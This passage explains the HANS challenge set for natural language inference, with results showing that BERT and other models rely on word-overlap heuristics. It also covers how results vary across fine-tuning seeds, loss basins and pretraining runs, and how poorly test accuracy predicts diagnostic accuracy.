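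A model that always follows the heuristics gets all 15,000 entailed pairs right and all 15,000 non-entailed pairs wrong. Its overall accuracy is 50%, the same as for guessing, so the two halves of HANS need separate scores.

### The 2019 results

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI, choosing ones that process sentences in different ways. DA (Decomposable Attention) matches words between the two sentences and ignores their order. ESIM, one of the models that did poorly on rare word pairs such as *Mars* and *Venus*, processes the words in sequence. SPINN combines words into phrases by following a parse tree, which the researchers supplied with each sentence. BERT was the strongest NLI model of the four and the only one with large-scale pretraining. One might expect DA to adopt the lexical overlap heuristic, ESIM the subsequence heuristic and SPINN the constituent heuristic. In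 fact all four models failed on all three groups:

| Model | MNLI test | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98% | 100% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96% | 96% | 93% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
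| BERT | 84% | 95% | 99% | 98% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

DA was bound to fail on some pairs because it does not receive word order. *The lawyer visited the doctors* and *The doctors visited the lawyer* are the same input to DA, so it cannot label one as entailed by the premise and the other as not entailed. ESIM does receive word order but apparently did not use it here.

SPINN had the lowest accuracy on MNLI but the highest on non-entailed subsequences. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the parse trees in its input helped, because the misleading subsequences are not units in those trees. SPINN was also slightly worse than the other models on entailed constituents, as one would expect of a model that relies less on the constituent heuristic. But it beat BERT by only two points on non-entailed subsequences, and both models got more than 90% of these pairs wrong.

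BERT did worse on the subsequence cases than on the constituent cases, although the constituent heuristic is narrower. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the sentence patterns they chose for the subsequence cases may be harder, or that BERT may have learned the subsequence heuristic with exceptions for certain constituents.

The results by subcase show more about what BERT had learned. The table gives accuracy on the fifteen non-entailed subcases, with example sentences that follow the HANS patterns.

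| Subcase | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow | DA | ESIM | SPINN | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap: subject-object swap | *The judge called the lawyer* | *The lawyer called the judge* | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Overlap: prepositional phrase | *The banker near the judge saw the doctors* | *The doctors saw the judge* | 0% | 0% | 1% | 25% |
| Overlap: relative clause | *The actor called the banker who the judge saw* | *The banker called the judge* | 4% | 4% | 6% | 18% |
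| Overlap: conjunction | *The doctor saw the judge and the tourist* | *The judge saw the tourist* | 0% | 0% | 1% | 39% |
| Overlap: passive | *The senator was helped by the manager* | *The senator helped the manager* | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Subsequence: clause after a verb | *The manager heard the secretary resigned* | *The manager heard the secretary* | 4% | 2% | 9% | 2% |
| Subsequence: prepositional phrase on subject | *The manager near the scientist shouted* | *The scientist shouted* | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
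| Subsequence: relative clause on subject | *The secretary that admired the senator danced* | *The senator danced* | 3% | 4% | 5% | 1% |
| Subsequence: shortened relative clause | *The doctors paid in the office resigned* | *The doctors paid in the office* | 4% | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Subsequence: missing comma | *Before the lawyers presented the judges arrived* | *The lawyers presented the judges* | 2% | 1% | 11% | 10% |
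| Constituent: inside a clause with *unless* or *if* | *Unless the senator ran, the judge slept* | *The senator ran* | 14% | 2% | 29% | 50% |
| Constituent: outside such a clause | *Unless the senator ran, the judge slept* | *The judge slept* | 1% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Constituent: after a verb such as *say* | *The tourist said that the lawyer danced* | *The lawyer danced* | 0% | 0% | 1% | 22% |
| Constituent: one side of *or* | *The judge resigned, or the athlete slept* | *The athlete slept* | 1% | 3% | 20% | 1% |
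| Constituent: after an adverb such as *probably* | *Probably the artist slept* | *The artist slept* | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8% |

BERT's 39% accuracy on non-entailed conjunctions came partly from a greater tendency to label conjunctions "non-entailment" in general. HANS also has conjunctions where the hypothesis does follow, as *The doctor saw the tourist* follows from the premise in the table. BERT got only 77% of those right, its lowest score on any entailed subcase. It therefore labeled 23% of the entailed conjunctions "non-entailment", compared with 39% of the non-entailed ones, which shows that it distinguished the two kinds to some extent.

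BERT seemed to have learned something about particular words. It rejected half of the hypotheses taken from a clause with *unless* or *if*, and correctly accepted every one taken from a clause with a word like *because*. But it wrongly accepted every hypothesis taken from the main clause of a conditional sentence. For example, *Unless the senator ran, the judge slept* leaves open whether the judge slept, but BERT treated such clauses as true. With passives, it accepted every hypothesis, whether the roles were right or reversed.

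Each figure in these tables is a single score, and BERT's scores on some subcases vary greatly between fine-tuning runs. But the general pattern has recurred. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, fine-tuned BERT three times and report an average MNLI accuracy of 84.6%. Average accuracy on the non-entailed HANS pairs was 9.5% for lexical overlap, 1.4% for subsequences and 5.3% for constituents.

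A model that follows the heuristics would be expected to score low on HANS, but other weaknesses could also produce low scores. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore tested more directly whether overlap influences a model's answers. They had GPT-4o rewrite MNLI pairs so that the two sentences shared fewer words but kept the same label. For each of three measures of overlap, BERT's average probability of entailment fell by more than 3 percentage points, their threshold for counting a change. Rewriting a sentence also changes other things about it, and a human reviewer found that 5 of 50 rewritten NLI pairs had not clearly kept their label. With those reservations, the experiment supports the view that overlap itself affects the answers.

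### Whether HANS is simply hard

If people also failed on HANS, low scores would be weak evidence that the models rely on shortcuts. McCoy and colleagues had 200 crowd workers each judge 57 pairs from HANS and ten easy control pairs. In five of the controls the two sentences were identical, and in the other five the hypothesis was the premise with *not* added. The researchers excluded the 105 workers who made a mistake on any control. Those workers had spent an average of 4.2 seconds on each pair, compared with 8.9 seconds for the 95 who remained.

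The remaining workers scored 76% on HANS, while workers from the same source had scored 92% on MNLI, so HANS is harder for people too. The difference is larger than it looks, because guessing gives 50% on HANS and only 33% on MNLI. The three linguists, who did not know about the project, scored 97%, which suggests that the labels are right and that a careful reader can identify them.

More importantly, the crowd workers' errors were distributed differently from BERT's. The workers were right on 75% of the entailed pairs and 77% of the non-entailed pairs, while BERT averaged 97% and 12%. If the workers had been following the overlap heuristics, their errors would have been concentrated on the non-entailed pairs, as BERT's were.

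Excluding more than half of the workers makes the 76% a poor estimate of how a typical crowd worker would do, but it probably does not explain the balance of errors. Someone who relied on word overlap could easily have passed the controls, because identical sentences do entail each other and the negated hypotheses contain new words. The exclusions mainly removed people who were not paying attention, since someone guessing between two answers would pass all ten controls only about once in a thousand attempts. Opposite biases on different subcases could still produce equal averages, if people were too ready to accept some patterns and too ready to reject others.

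People show this bias on other tests. In the comprehension questions of *What Makes Language Models Good-enough?* (2024), participants scored 96.7% when the right answer was "yes" and 76.5% when it was "no". The paper suggests that they tended to say "yes" when the question shared words with the text. People's balanced errors on HANS therefore do not rule out an effect of word overlap, but the gap in that experiment was 20 percentage points, compared with 85 for BERT on HANS.

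Some HANS subcases are known to mislead human readers. In *Before the lawyers presented the judges arrived*, most people at first read *the judges* as the object of *presented*, and have to reinterpret the sentence when they reach *arrived*. Linguists call these garden-path sentences. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment by Christianson and colleagues in which people read the sentence *As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic*. Some then answered "yes" when asked whether Jerry had played the violin.

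Garden-path sentences remain difficult for newer models. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, found that people and a wide range of large language models struggled with questions about them. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 46.8% on garden-path sentences and 93.7% on other difficult structures.

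Garden paths can explain only a small part of the HANS results, because they occur in three of the fifteen non-entailed subcases. BERT also scored 0% on subject-object swaps, whose sentences have five ordinary words and which people understand easily.

Another version of the objection is that HANS is hard for models because its constructions are rare in MNLI, whatever the overlap. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, point out that a test cannot vary the label and keep full overlap without changing something else, such as active to passive. A model then has to understand the passive as well as resist the overlap, and a wrong answer does not show which of the two went wrong. For comparison, they took pairs from MNLI's own development set in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words occur in the premise:

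| Model | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed | MNLI high overlap, entailed | MNLI high overlap, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2% | 12.9% | 96.4% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9% | 56.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% |

BERT-base is the smaller version of BERT, which McCoy and colleagues also used. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but more pretraining. Both models did far better on the MNLI pairs. Joshi and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar constructions may account for part of the drop on HANS.

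The comparison is weaker than it seems, because the MNLI pairs need only 80% overlap, while HANS pairs have 100%. In Rajaee and colleagues' SNLI experiment, that difference alone lowered BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 83.0% at 80–99% overlap to 13.3% at full overlap. Joshi and colleagues reported nearly the same scores, 82.5% on the MNLI pairs and 12.9% on HANS. Crowd workers wrote the SNLI pairs, so HANS's templates cannot be responsible for the low score there.

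Joshi and colleagues are still right that the construction matters. If overlap were the only influence, BERT would have done equally badly on all fifteen subcases, but its scores range from 0% to 50%. A HANS score thus reflects both how strongly overlap biases a model towards predicting entailment and how well the model can use a particular construction to overcome that bias.

### Data or architecture

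The failures could come from the training data, which contain few exceptions to the heuristics, or from the design of the models. McCoy and colleagues attribute them mostly to the data. Goldberg had reported earlier in 2019 that BERT is good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. Yet BERT scored 0% on the HANS pairs that swap the two. Fine-tuning on a dataset as small as MNLI is unlikely to have erased that ability. More probably, BERT never learned from MNLI that the ability was relevant to inference. McCoy and colleagues also found that BERT and ESIM classified HANS pairs almost perfectly when the training data included pairs of the same kinds, so the design of these two models does not rule out success.

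To find where the bias comes from, Rajaee and colleagues tested BERT before fine-tuning. They put each pair into a sentence with a masked word and checked whether BERT rated *yes*, *maybe* or *no* most likely to fill the gap. It scored 57.5% on the entailed HANS pairs and 53.1% on the others, so it did not strongly favour either label. After training on 32 labelled MNLI examples, it scored 98.3% on the entailed pairs and 3.3% on the others.

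The untrained model scored only 42.0% on MNLI, not far above chance, so its balance is not a sign of understanding. But the balance does suggest that the bias arises when a model learns the task. The bias arose even with small training sets that Rajaee and colleagues had balanced to contain equal numbers of each label at each level of overlap. With the largest balanced sets, BERT scored 86.8% on entailed HANS pairs and 15.8% on non-entailed pairs, although the results varied widely between runs. An excess of overlapping entailments in the data therefore cannot be the whole explanation. BERT also seems to learn to use overlap very readily.

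Model design also matters. SPINN did better than DA and ESIM on non-entailed subsequences and constituents after training on the same pairs, so MNLI must contain some evidence against the heuristics that a suitable model can use. In *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) argue that a test is fair only if the training data are sufficient for the generalisation it requires. By this standard, one could defend a model that fails on HANS by arguing that MNLI didn't contain enough evidence to learn from. But standard neural networks also failed on artificial datasets that Geiger and colleagues built to be provably fair. Only models designed for the task, which combined the premise and hypothesis step by step, did well, and even they made some errors.

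The clearest evidence that both factors matter comes from Tu and colleagues. They fine-tuned several models on the same MNLI pairs, each with five seeds, for up to 20 passes over the data rather than the usual three or four:

| Model | Pretraining text | MNLI | HANS, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pretraining | none | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT-base | 16 GB | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT-large | 16 GB | 86.2% | 71.4% |
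| RoBERTa-base | 160 GB | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 160 GB | 89.1% | 77.1% |

The HANS figures here cover both entailed and non-entailed pairs, so a model that always follows the heuristics scores 50%. If RoBERTa-large got nearly all the entailed pairs right, its 77.1% means it got a little over half of the non-entailed pairs right. Larger models and more pretraining text thus helped considerably without any change to the labelled data. The improvement was uneven, though. In more recent experiments by Ravuru and Srivastava, RoBERTa-base reached 80.5% on non-entailed lexical overlap pairs but only 40.7% on constituents and 30.2% on subsequences.

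Tu and colleagues then removed non-entailed pairs from the training set, starting with those that had the most overlap. After they removed 6.4% of the data, most of the pretrained models fell back to about 50% on HANS. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not cause this drop. Pretraining had apparently made the models better at learning from the few exceptions in MNLI, rather than teaching them by itself to reject overlapping hypotheses.

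Learning from those exceptions also took longer. BERT-base's accuracy on the MNLI development set levelled off after about three passes over the training data, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Stopping training when MNLI accuracy levelled off would have missed most of the gain on HANS.

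## A hundred training runs with nearly the same test score

The 2019 HANS results give one score for BERT on each subcase, so they do not show how much of that score was luck. To find out, McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned the smaller BERT on MNLI 100 times. Every run started from the same pretrained weights and made three passes over the same training pairs. Only the random seed differed, which changed the order of the pairs and the starting weights of the layer added for NLI. That layer holds about 2,300 of the network's 110 million weights.

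The researchers then tested each model on HANS and on the 9,815 pairs of the matched MNLI development set, which they had kept out of training. (The labels of the official test set are not public.)

### Agreement on the standard test

On MNLI, the 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, so the best model got only about 120 more pairs right than the worst. On average, two models gave the same answer on 93.1% of the pairs. If models with 84% accuracy made their mistakes independently, two of them would agree on only about 72%.

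All 100 models were right on 6,526 pairs, and all were wrong on 526. Some of the 526 have doubtful labels. In one, the premise gives a figure for empty hospital beds, and the hypothesis attributes the figure to a report. The official label is "entailment", although the premise doesn't mention a report. Other pairs require knowledge of the world, such as that nodding is different from shaking one's head. One pair resembles a HANS example. In the premise, Ca'daan leaves Whitebelly behind and borrows Gray Cloud, while in the hypothesis he borrows Whitebelly.

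The other 2,763 pairs, 28% of the set, were classified correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others. Two models disagreed on about 680 pairs on average, several times the gap between the highest and lowest numbers of correct answers. Even on the standard test, the models differed more than their scores suggest, because most of the differences cancelled out in the average.

### Variation on HANS

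On HANS, the models did almost equally well on the entailed pairs but differed greatly on some of the others:

| Group of HANS pairs | Minimum | Maximum | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed: overlap | 93% | 98% | 96% | 1 |
| Entailed: subsequence | 98% | 100% | 99% | under 1 |
| Entailed: constituent | 96% | 100% | 99% | 1 |
| Not entailed: overlap | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 |
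| Not entailed: subsequence | 1% | 14% | 5% | 2 |
| Not entailed: constituent | 3% | 24% | 13% | 4 |

The next table covers twelve of the fifteen non-entailed subcases. The last column repeats the score of the single BERT model from 2019.

| Non-entailed subcase | Minimum | Maximum | Mean | Standard deviation | 2019 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap: subject-object swap | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 | 0% |
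| Overlap: prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 | 25% |
| Overlap: relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 | 18% |
| Overlap: conjunction | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 | 39% |
| Overlap: passive | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 | 0% |
| Subsequence: clause after a verb | 0% | 5% | 2% | 1 | 2% |
| Subsequence: prepositional phrase on subject | 0% | 35% | 12% | 7 | 6% |
| Subsequence: shortened relative clause | 0% | 2% | 0% | under 1 | 0% |
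| Constituent: inside a clause with *unless* or *if* | 14% | 70% | 41% | 12 | 50% |
| Constituent: outside such a clause | 0% | 3% | 0% | 1 | 0% |
| Constituent: after a verb such as *say* | 2% | 42% | 17% | 8 | 22% |
| Constituent: one side of *or* | 0% | 3% | 0% | 1 | 1% |

The 2019 model scored below the mean on all five overlap subcases. It scored 0% on subject-object swaps, while the average run got about a fifth of these pairs right and the best got two thirds. The 2019 result alone could have led a reader to conclude wrongly that BERT trained on MNLI always ignores who did what to whom.

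On five of the subcases in the table, including passives, no run scored above 5%. These failures do not depend on the seed, so they reflect how this pretrained BERT behaves when fine-tuned on MNLI in the usual way. A single run is enough to detect them, but it shows very little about performance on the swaps.

McCoy and colleagues describe the results as reasonably consistent on every group except non-entailed overlap. That is true of the group averages, but accuracy on one constituent subcase ranges from 14% to 70% across runs. This variation changes the constituent average little because accuracy on other subcases in the group stays near zero.

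A bias toward answering "non-entailment" would raise a model's score on the non-entailed pairs, but it can explain only a small part of the variation, since no run scored below 93% on the entailed overlap pairs. The better runs must have distinguished valid from invalid hypotheses to some extent. The comparison is rough because the two halves of HANS use partly different constructions. The bias may matter more for conjunctions, where accuracy on the entailed pairs ranged from 72% to 92%.

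Researchers had already found large differences between runs on artificial tasks. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Weber and colleagues, in which 50 networks learned to replace symbols. All scored above 99% on the standard test, but on one test of generalisation they ranged from nearly 0% to over 90%. In such experiments, researchers deliberately left certain kinds of examples out of the training sets. The MNLI results show that training on ordinary crowdsourced data can also produce large differences between runs.

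This variation makes it hard to compare published results. According to *Generalization in NLI* (2021), reported scores for plain BERT-base on the whole of HANS range from 50.0% to 62.5%. The group means from the 100 runs imply an average of about 57%. The highest published figure matches the result of Tu and colleagues, who trained for much longer, so seeds are not the only cause of the spread. Still, a new method that gains a few points over one ordinary run may have gained them by luck. Researchers cannot solve the problem by choosing a good seed, since *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared five seeds on a range of language tasks and found none that was better in general, including the popular 42.

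### Basins in the loss surface

Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct labels low probability. If each setting of the weights is a point on a landscape whose height is the loss, training moves downhill from the starting point. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the landscape for MNLI has many low points that are about equally good, some for models that use syntax and some for models that do not. The starting weights and the order of the examples then determine which low point a run reaches.

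If they are right, researchers can make runs more alike by using models with a stronger built-in preference for certain kinds of rules, or by adding training examples of more constructions, so that ignoring syntax raises the loss. McCoy and colleagues point out that people arrive at similar grammars even though they hear very different sentences as children.

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, investigated the landscape directly, using the same 100 models. They mixed the weights of two models, *A* and *B*, in varying proportions:

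$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B , \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1 .$$

Here *θ* stands for all the weights of a model, and *α* = 0.5 gives the average of each pair of weights. As *α* goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves along a straight line from *B* to *A*. If the two models lie in the same valley, the loss should stay low all the way. If a ridge separates them, it should rise in between. The height of the barrier is the largest amount by which the loss exceeds a weighted average of the losses at the two ends:

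$$\mathrm{BH}(\theta_A,\theta_B) = \max_{\alpha}\,\bigl[L(\theta_\alpha) - \bigl(\alpha L(\theta_A) + (1-\alpha)L(\theta_B)\bigr)\bigr].$$

Suppose *A* has a loss of 0.42 and *B* a loss of 0.44. If the model halfway between them has a loss of 0.58, the barrier there is 0.58 − 0.43 = 0.15. Juneja and colleagues measured the distance between models by the convexity gap, which is the highest barrier on any stretch of the line. They calculated it from the loss on 512 MNLI pairs, at steps of one tenth along the line.

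They first compared the five runs that did best on non-entailed overlap pairs with the five that did worst. Loss was low along the lines between models in the same group, but lines between the two groups tended to cross a loss barrier. They then grouped all 100 runs by convexity gap and found two clusters, or basins, of 88 and 12 runs. The table gives mean accuracy, with standard deviations in brackets.

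| | Larger basin (88 runs) | Smaller basin (12 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.4% (0.2) | 83.9% (0.2) |
| HANS, non-entailed overlap | 30.1% (11.0) | 9.6% (3.3) |

The sorting used only MNLI data, yet it picked out a group of runs that all scored below about 16% on the overlap pairs. Juneja and colleagues interpret the smaller basin as one where models match words and the larger as one where they use syntax. The second description overstates what those models do, since they still get 70% of these pairs wrong. The researchers also found that sharpness, meaning how quickly the loss rises around a model, predicted HANS scores much less well than the basin did.

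The means and deviations in the table imply that the two basins account for only about 29% of the variance in overlap scores. The rest is variation between runs in the same basin, nearly all of it in the larger one. The boundary between the basins is gradual, in that runs in the larger basin that lie near it behave a little more like the word-matching runs.

The basins are separate along straight lines but not along every route. Juneja and colleagues found a bent path between a model that did well on the overlap pairs and one that did badly. The MNLI loss stayed almost constant along this path, although the loss on HANS overlap pairs rose to a peak. This result weakens the idea of isolated low points but supports the more important part of McCoy and colleagues' account, that models with very different treatments of syntax can fit MNLI equally well.

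More training might move the word-matching runs into the larger basin. Juneja and colleagues checked this with paraphrase-recognition models, which also formed two basins. Some models near the boundary crossed it late in training, but those deep inside a basin moved further in.

The basins depend on the model and the training procedure. When the researchers trained the new layer alone before fine-tuning the whole network, the two clusters largely disappeared. The random starting weights of that layer may help determine the basin, which would explain this result, because training the layer alone brings all runs to nearly the same starting point. However, the overlap scores shifted only slightly, so this change does not eliminate the heuristic. RoBERTa, which did better on the overlap pairs, formed no clear clusters.

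### MNLI accuracy and the HANS subsets

The small differences in MNLI accuracy are not entirely random with respect to HANS. The conference version of the paper, *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2023), includes correlations between MNLI accuracy and accuracy on each group of HANS pairs across the runs:

| Group of HANS pairs | Entailed | Not entailed |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.01 | 0.49 |
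| Subsequence | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Constituent | 0.35 | −0.33 |

A correlation of 0.49 is moderate. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the run with the higher MNLI score in a pair will also score higher on non-entailed overlap about two times in three. More than half of this correlation comes from the difference between the basins, because the 12 word-matching runs scored lower on both tests. Among the other 88 runs, MNLI accuracy must be a considerably weaker predictor of the non-entailed overlap score.

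Combining these correlations with the spread of each group gives a correlation of roughly 0.4 between MNLI accuracy and accuracy on all of HANS. This is well above the rank correlation of 0.07 that the underspecification study found in a different set of 100 models.

The negative figure for constituents means that runs with higher MNLI accuracy tended to do worse on the non-entailed constituent pairs. Juneja and colleagues warn against treating a high score on this subset as a sign of better generalisation. They conjecture that the runs which avoid the constituent heuristic have mostly failed to learn syntax, because a model has to recognise constituents before it can follow a heuristic about them. Runs with high scores on the non-entailed pairs did tend to lie in the word-matching basin and to reject more of the constituents that the premise does entail.

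This conjecture does not explain why the word-matching runs reject some constituents, since a model that always followed the lexical overlap heuristic would accept every constituent and score 0% on this subset. The runs may have learned rules about short sequences of words, such as rejecting a hypothesis that comes directly after *unless* or *said that* in the premise. Such a rule would need little knowledge of sentence structure, and it would fit the finding that almost every run accepted the main clause of the same *unless* sentences.

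The smaller basin may simply contain worse models, since its MNLI accuracy is also lower. Against this, Juneja and colleagues note that all 12 of its runs fall at least 1.3 standard deviations below the larger basin's mean on the overlap pairs, but at least 1.0 below it on MNLI. This is weak evidence, because the gap between the two basins' means is larger on MNLI (2.5 standard deviations) than on the overlap pairs (1.9). The MNLI gap may be exaggerated, however, because the researchers used the same MNLI examples to find the basins and to measure accuracy. The negative correlation for constituents is a better argument, because models that were worse in general should do worse on those pairs too.

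### Where the models diverge

A further experiment located the difference inside the network. BERT-base passes a sentence pair through twelve layers, each transforming the previous layer's output. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another, a technique called stitching. If the stitched model still performs well on MNLI, the second model's later layers can use the output of the first model's early layers.

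From the 100 runs, the researchers took the ten models that scored best on non-entailed overlap pairs and the ten that scored worst. They then stitched every pair of models, joining the early layers of one to the later layers of the other. Two models from the same group combined with almost no loss of accuracy, wherever the join was. Models from different groups also combined well if the join came early, but accuracy on MNLI dropped significantly once more than about three quarters of the layers came from the first model. A statistical comparison of the layers' outputs, without any stitching, separated the two groups at about the same depth.

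All 20 models thus seem to process sentences similarly through most of the network and to differ mainly in the last few layers. Some of this similarity is expected because every run started from the same pretrained weights. The result is also not fully independent of the work on basins, because the ten worst runs probably include many of the 12 in the smaller basin. The new finding is that a more successful model can use the early layers of models that fail on HANS. This fits the view that BERT fails on subject-object swaps mostly because it doesn't apply what it learned in pretraining.

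### Repeating the pretraining

All 100 runs shared one pretrained network, and McCoy and colleagues suspected that repeating the pretraining would add more variation. Few researchers have the computing resources to check, since a single pretraining run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) repeated the pretraining 25 times with different seeds, released the resulting models, and fine-tuned each one five times on MNLI.

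Accuracy on the non-entailed HANS pairs varied by nearly 20 percentage points across pretraining seeds. Each pretrained network had only five fine-tuning runs, so some of this variation may still come from the fine-tuning seeds. The researchers also measured how often two models with different fine-tuning seeds gave the same answer, which isolates the effect of pretraining better.

| Test | Agreement, same pretraining seed | Agreement, different pretraining seeds |
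|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 93.6% | 90.1% |
| HANS, not entailed | 88.3% | 81.9% |

Agreement on the HANS pairs is high mainly because most models make the same mistake, answering "entailment". Changing the pretraining seed increases disagreement by about 55% on both datasets, from 6.4% to 9.9% on MNLI and from 11.7% to 18.1% on the HANS pairs. Sellam and colleagues emphasise that agreement falls by more points on HANS (6.4, compared with 3.5 on MNLI), but the models already disagreed more on HANS. Repeating the pretraining therefore seems to make models differ more in general, not especially on unusual constructions.

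For the same reason, the averages from the 100 runs describe one released copy of BERT. Another copy, with the same design and pretraining method, could have a noticeably different average on HANS.

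## How well test accuracy predicts accuracy on diagnostic sets

The hundred runs show that models with nearly equal MNLI scores can differ widely on HANS. How well test accuracy predicts accuracy on diagnostic sets depends on which models one compares. Among runs that differ only in their seed, it predicts HANS accuracy poorly. It also predicts accuracy on many diagnostic sets poorly among checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different points in training. Among models that differ in size, design and pretraining, it predicts HANS accuracy well, with important exceptions.

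### Checkpoints of one run

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and several other models on SNLI and MNLI together, using ten seeds for each model. They saved a checkpoint every 500 batches, which gave 117 checkpoints over about two passes through the data. They then tested on three standard sets (SNLI and the two MNLI sets) and twelve diagnostic sets. To find out how far two sets *i* and *j* agree about which checkpoints are better, they calculated

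$$\mathrm{Corr}_{i,j} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\mathrm{Spearman}\Bigl[(a^i_{t,s})_{t=1}^{T},\,(a^j_{t,s})_{t=1}^{T}\Bigr].$$

Here *a* with indices *i*, *t* and *s* is the accuracy on set *i* of checkpoint *t* from the run with seed *s*. *T* is the number of checkpoints and *S* is the set of seeds. The formula ranks the checkpoints within each run and averages the resulting correlations, so differences between seeds don't affect it.

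Accuracies on the three standard sets correlated above 0.95 with each other. Most other pairs of sets correlated weakly. Two of the tests by Naik and colleagues, numerical reasoning and word overlap, had especially low correlations with the standard sets.

A correlation of 0.95 is less impressive here than it looks. A network cannot do the task at all at the start of fine-tuning, so its scores on all the standard sets rise together, which is enough to produce similar rankings. This shared rise makes the low correlations more informative, because accuracy on those diagnostic sets does not follow even the general improvement. On the numerical test, two neighbouring checkpoints could have very different scores. Tu and colleagues found in their longer runs that HANS accuracy can keep rising after MNLI accuracy has levelled off.

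Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, asked a related question about checkpoints. If a checkpoint does better on one diagnostic set than its test accuracy would suggest, does it also do better on others? They fine-tuned two families of language models, OPT and OLMo2, with between 2.7 and 32 billion weights, and tracked each model's accuracy on HANS and six other sets from outside the training data. For each set *d*, they fitted a curve *f* that predicts accuracy on *d* from accuracy on the standard test. The residual for checkpoint *t* is the part that the curve does not predict:

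$$e^d_t = s^d_t - f^d(s^{\text{standard}}_t).$$

The partial correlation between two sets, which is the correlation between their residuals, had no stable pattern. For the same two sets, it could be strongly positive for one model and negative for another, and neither larger models nor a different training set made the results more consistent. A checkpoint that does unusually well on HANS may therefore do unusually badly on another set. These models learned the task from at most 128 labelled examples, so the finding may not apply to models trained on all of MNLI.

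### Runs with different seeds

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* reports a rank correlation of 0.07 between MNLI and HANS accuracy across 100 models. The models came from five copies of BERT-large, pretrained with different seeds and each fine-tuned on MNLI 20 times. All 100 scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the matched MNLI set and between 83.8% and 84.7% on the mismatched set.

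The table shows the rank correlation between matched MNLI accuracy and accuracy on each other test, with 95% intervals in brackets. All the tests except HANS and MNLI itself come from Naik and colleagues, and most of these have matched and mismatched versions.

| Test | Matched version | Mismatched version |
|---|---|---|
| Standard MNLI pairs | – | 0.11 (−0.10 to 0.31) |
| Spelling errors | 0.40 (0.21 to 0.56) | 0.43 (0.24 to 0.58) |
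| Length mismatch | 0.33 (0.13 to 0.50) | −0.03 (−0.24 to 0.18) |
| Negation | 0.17 (−0.04 to 0.36) | 0.09 (−0.12 to 0.29) |
| Word overlap | 0.08 (−0.13 to 0.28) | −0.07 (−0.27 to 0.14) |
| Antonyms | 0.05 (−0.16 to 0.26) | 0.01 (−0.20 to 0.21) |
| Numerical reasoning (one version) | 0.18 (−0.03 to 0.38) | – |
| HANS (one version) | 0.07 (−0.14 to 0.27) | – |

Only three of the thirteen intervals exclude zero. The intervals are about as wide as the usual formula gives for 100 independent models, but these models come in five groups, each sharing a pretrained network, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

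Test accuracy correlates most strongly with accuracy on misspelled pairs. This may be because a misspelled MNLI pair is still much like an ordinary one, but that doesn't easily explain why matched accuracy correlates at 0.43 with accuracy on misspelled mismatched pairs and at only 0.11 with accuracy on mismatched pairs spelled normally.

The diagnostic sets also correlate weakly with each other. HANS's correlations with the other sets range from −0.1 to 0.2, including 0.2 with the word overlap test. The higher correlations are mostly between similar tests. For example, the two antonym tests correlate at 0.8, and the negation and word overlap tests, which both add an irrelevant phrase to the hypothesis, correlate at 0.4 to 0.5.

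The paper attributes these results to underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on new examples from the training distribution but differ from each other in how they treat other examples. The procedure selects only for accuracy on the training distribution, so arbitrary details such as the random seed determine which of these models a run produces.

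Models can also fail because a shortcut improves test accuracy, so the most accurate model has to use it. The paper cites a skin cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had used to mark suspicious spots. All well-trained models should then have the same fault. If only some do, the training data don't determine whether a model will have it.

BERT's results on HANS do not fit either description neatly. In the 100 runs by McCoy and colleagues, accuracy on subject-object swaps varied widely, as expected from underspecification, but every run failed on non-entailed passives. High accuracy on MNLI does not require that failure, since a model that handled passives correctly would score no lower on it. The more likely cause is the pretraining and fine-tuning method that all the runs shared.

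The mismatched MNLI set, like the matched set, consists of ordinary crowdsourced pairs, yet the correlation between accuracy on the two sets is only 0.11 (first row of the table). Weak correlations among these models are therefore not limited to rare constructions, and the 0.07 does not by itself show that test accuracy is unrelated to syntax.

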